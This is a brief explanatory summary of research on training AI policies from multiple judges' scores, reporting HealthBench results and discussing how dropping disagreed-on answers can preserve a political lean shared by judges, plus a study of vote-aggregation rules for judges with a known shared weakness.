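Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained policies on rewards from pairs of judges. On HealthBench, a policy trained on the simple average of two judges' scores reached 0.307, while policies trained on each judge alone reached 0.296 and 0.338. A second method gave more weight to confident scores and ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. With a different pair of judges, it reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. The gain on the science test was too small to distinguish from chance.

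The researchers say their method reduces the biases of individual judges but not the biases the judges share. Dropping answers that the judges disagree on could even protect a shared political lean. If two left-leaning judges both overrate an answer, it stays in the training data. If a right-leaning judge replaces one of them and objects strongly, the method drops the answer, so the policy learns nothing from the objection. A policy that already leaned left might then keep that lean.

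Hossain and colleagues tested a rule for combining judges' votes when a known group of judges shares a weakness. It ranks each decision by how many judges outside that group support it, so a developer who knew that four of ten judges leaned left could rely more on the other six. No single rule worked best in every situation, and they recommend using a trusted set of examples to choose one. On eight datasets about factual accuracy, their selection method chose ordinary majority voting every time. For political labels, the trusted examples would have to come from raters on both sides.
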